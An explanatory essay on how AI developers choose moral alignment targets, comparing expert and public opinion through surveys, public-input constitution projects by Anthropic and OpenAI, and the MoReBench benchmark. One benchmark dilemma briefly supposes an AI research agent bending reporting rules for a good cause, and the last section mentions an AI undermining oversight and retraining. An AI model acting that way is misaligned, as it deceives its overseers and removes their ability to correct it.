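Participants in the Moral Machine judged what a car should do. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tested whether people answer differently when they think about the engineers who program a machine. In the experiment, 1,002 American adults read about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it, which would kill one. Each participant read one of four versions of the scenario.

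| Whose action participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. They were stricter when the story mentioned the engineers, even when the question was still about the robot. Some of these differences are close to what chance could produce, but the 13-point gap between the robot and the engineers in the last column is not.

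Participants presumably already knew that someone programs robots, so the mention of engineers gave them hardly any new information. The shift may be a framing effect, like the ones that changed philosophers' answers about the trolley problem. But it could also be reasonable, because a repairman decides once, in a few seconds, while engineers decide in advance, with time to think, for every robot the company sells. Either way, a developer who wants to follow public opinion must first decide which question to ask, and the Moral Machine's data cover only one version.

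### What two companies did with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants could vote on proposed rules or add their own on an online platform called Polis.

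In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic estimates that the public's rules and its in-house constitution shared about half their ideas. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Polis divided the participants into two groups with different opinions, and a rule needed support from both. This requirement excluded the most divisive proposals, such as putting the needs of marginalized communities first or putting individual liberty before collective welfare.

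In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. This result favors the public, but the bias test covered stereotypes about groups such as the old and the disabled, so it is weak evidence of whether the model would give better advice on abortion or assisted dying. The model was also an experiment, and the main effect on Claude itself was one principle about respecting people with disabilities, which Anthropic added in 2024.

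OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

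The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. If it measures agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, which its staff then reviewed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its rules on political content. It did not adopt participants' more permissive preferences on erotica or on political messages tailored to particular people. OpenAI argued that participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as mass manipulation. That is a fair objection to following the rankings directly, but OpenAI did not explain those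 risks to participants and ask them again, or show them the final proposals.

A single set of rules also can't easily represent a divided public. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared language models with Reddit users on 1,618 personal dilemmas, such as whether a parent of two may refuse to pay for a brother's degree. The models matched the users well when nearly all the users agreed. When the users were evenly split, the models often kept giving the same verdict, and even a panel of several models missed the users' division by about 30 percentage points. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values they cited, compared with 35% for the users' ten most common. Reddit users are not a representative sample of any country, but a model that gives a firm verdict when people are evenly split would misrepresent any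 public.

### Marking a model against philosophers

Chiu and colleagues' *MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt to test language models against expert moral reasoning. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for what a good analysis of 1,000 dilemmas should include or avoid. One dilemma concerns a friend's unappealing home-cooked meal, and another concerns an AI research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

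Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviews the list. Another language model then checks which criteria an analysis meets. An analysis does not score higher for reaching a particular verdict. When experts wrote good essays for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored almost equally (0.53 and 0.55). *MoReBench* therefore mainly tests what Mintz-Woo calls weak expertise.

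The 14 models tested in 2025 satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that such results understate the models' ability. They argue that a good answer need not mention every relevant consideration, so they asked the models to list criteria, as the experts had done. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule about generality. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' original scores by an average of 18 points.

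The objection about faulty criteria is strong and shows that an expert marking scheme can contain plain mistakes. The coverage result is less impressive, because a small model from 2023 covered 86% of the philosophers' points, a higher share than one of the three leading models did, although its ordinary answers scored far lower. Listing considerations is apparently easy for language models, and doing so doesn't show that a model can weigh them.

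### Ethical theory in Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell. Anthropic writes that it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its ethical theorizing, since many people with no interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely. It wants Claude to treat moral questions as open, like unsolved questions in science, and to take intuitions seriously even when they fit no system. It does not tell Claude to follow Kant, utilitarianism or any other theory.

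The constitution also uses ordinary moral opinion as a check on Claude's conduct. Claude may reach unusual conclusions in discussion, but it should act within basic norms that most people share, such as those against lying and exploitation. If an argument leads Claude to violate these norms, Anthropic wants Claude to suspect the argument, however convincing it seems. The target therefore combines expert and public opinion, since a philosopher wrote the document but it relies on common morality to catch mistakes typical of philosophers.

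This safeguard depends on whose norms count as shared. It would have stopped William Smith's argument for slavery if he had applied it to everyone he wrote about, including the enslaved, but it would have encouraged him if he had asked only white Virginians.

### Why people's ratings of advice don't measure correctness

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported an experiment in which Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

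The correctness ratings measure what readers believed, because there were no established right answers to check the advice against. Readers who need advice on a hard question are poorly placed to judge it, which is Cholbi's credentials problem. They may prefer advice that is longer, warmer, or closer to what they already thought. GPT-4o also had an advantage, since OpenAI trains its models partly on people's preferences between answers. Appiah writes for newspaper readers too, but without feedback from millions of such comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that people will accept a chatbot's moral advice, which makes it more important that the advice be right.

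### Why neither kind of authority suffices alone

Steingrüber and Baum ask what could justify building one set of values into a system that other people have to use. Knowing which moral constraints were correct would be enough. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether moral questions have single correct answers, and how anyone could find them. Experts therefore can't justify imposing their constraints just by saying that those constraints are correct.

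Defenders of democratic alignment want to fill this gap with a political justification, that constraints are legitimate because the people affected had a say in them. They may add that the public will choose better. Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about the second claim. People may know their own interests better than experts do, but they sometimes vote against those interests. The jury theorem favours large groups only under demanding conditions, and it could also support relying on a large group of experts. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made democracy attractive.

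The argument from legitimacy works only if an AI system's constraints coerce its users, that coercion would otherwise be wrong, and a democratic procedure would justify it when an expert one could not. A user who is free to switch to another chatbot is hardly coerced. Users have a stronger complaint if one company controls the only good system, but those outvoted in a democratic procedure may still feel imposed upon. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be sufficient alone, and suggest combining them, with safeguards against AI monopolies. For example, the public could list the relevant considerations, and experts could add missing ones or veto others.

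Americans seem open to such a combination. In 2022, about 1,000 online participants judged seven ways of arriving at good social policy. Democracy was the favourite, while "a team of world-class experts" scored only slightly above neutral. But participants were clearly positive about a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, so they may object less to expertise than to experts who present a single view. On average, they still accepted democracy and debate when told to imagine that the result contradicted their own view of abortion. However, they gave up nothing by answering this way, and most expected each method to lead to conclusions closer to their own. In a later survey of similar size, letting the company choose an AI system's instructions was the least popular option.

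### What a safer target would be

A target could be safer because it leads to fewer moral errors, smaller errors, or errors that are easier to correct, and these criteria can conflict. Suppose one target causes ten errors a year that each do 1 unit of harm, and another causes two that each do 10 units. The second causes fewer errors but twice as much harm each year (20 units against 10). But if the developer takes ten years to notice and fix the first target's errors and only one year to fix the second's, the first does 100 units of harm in total and the second does 20, so the second is safer.

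No study shows that either ethicists or the public would make fewer errors, because nobody has an agreed list of right answers to hard moral questions. A target that combines both groups' opinions has an advantage if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose experts are wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and the public on 30%, independently of each other. They will agree on 62% of questions and be wrong on fewer than one in ten of those (6 out of 62). An AI system could firmly answer the questions they agree on and set out both sides of the rest. But if both groups have absorbed the same prejudice, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the system will state it with more confidence.

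The size of an AI system's moral errors depends more on the limits on its actions than on the average accuracy of the judgments it follows. Common norms can stop an expert from following a clever argument to a terrible conclusion. An expert rule can protect a minority that a majority would sacrifice, as the German commission's rule protects the old. A mixed target that gives both groups a veto over drastic actions would prevent more large errors than a target based on either group alone. It would also block some good actions, as Britain's Medical Research Council did when it refused to fund IVF. Vetoes are therefore most useful when an action can't be undone and least useful when refusing to act is harmful.

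How easily errors can be corrected depends partly on the technique. Anyone can read a written rule, object to it and propose a better one, but a mistake spread across a million ratings is hard to find, whether philosophers or the public supplied them. Experts usually publish reasons for their moral judgments, though they may end up evaluating their own work. A new poll can update a target based on public opinion, but if people learn their morals from chatbots, the poll will partly measure what developers taught the chatbots.

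A target that combines expert and public opinion is likely to be the easiest to correct if the people harmed by its mistakes can report them and someone other than the developer can insist on a change. Anthropic's constitution partly supports correction by instructing Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and retrain it, even when its own ethical judgment conflicts with them. This helps only if the people retraining it recognize the mistake. In both companies' public-input projects, company staff decided how to use the results.
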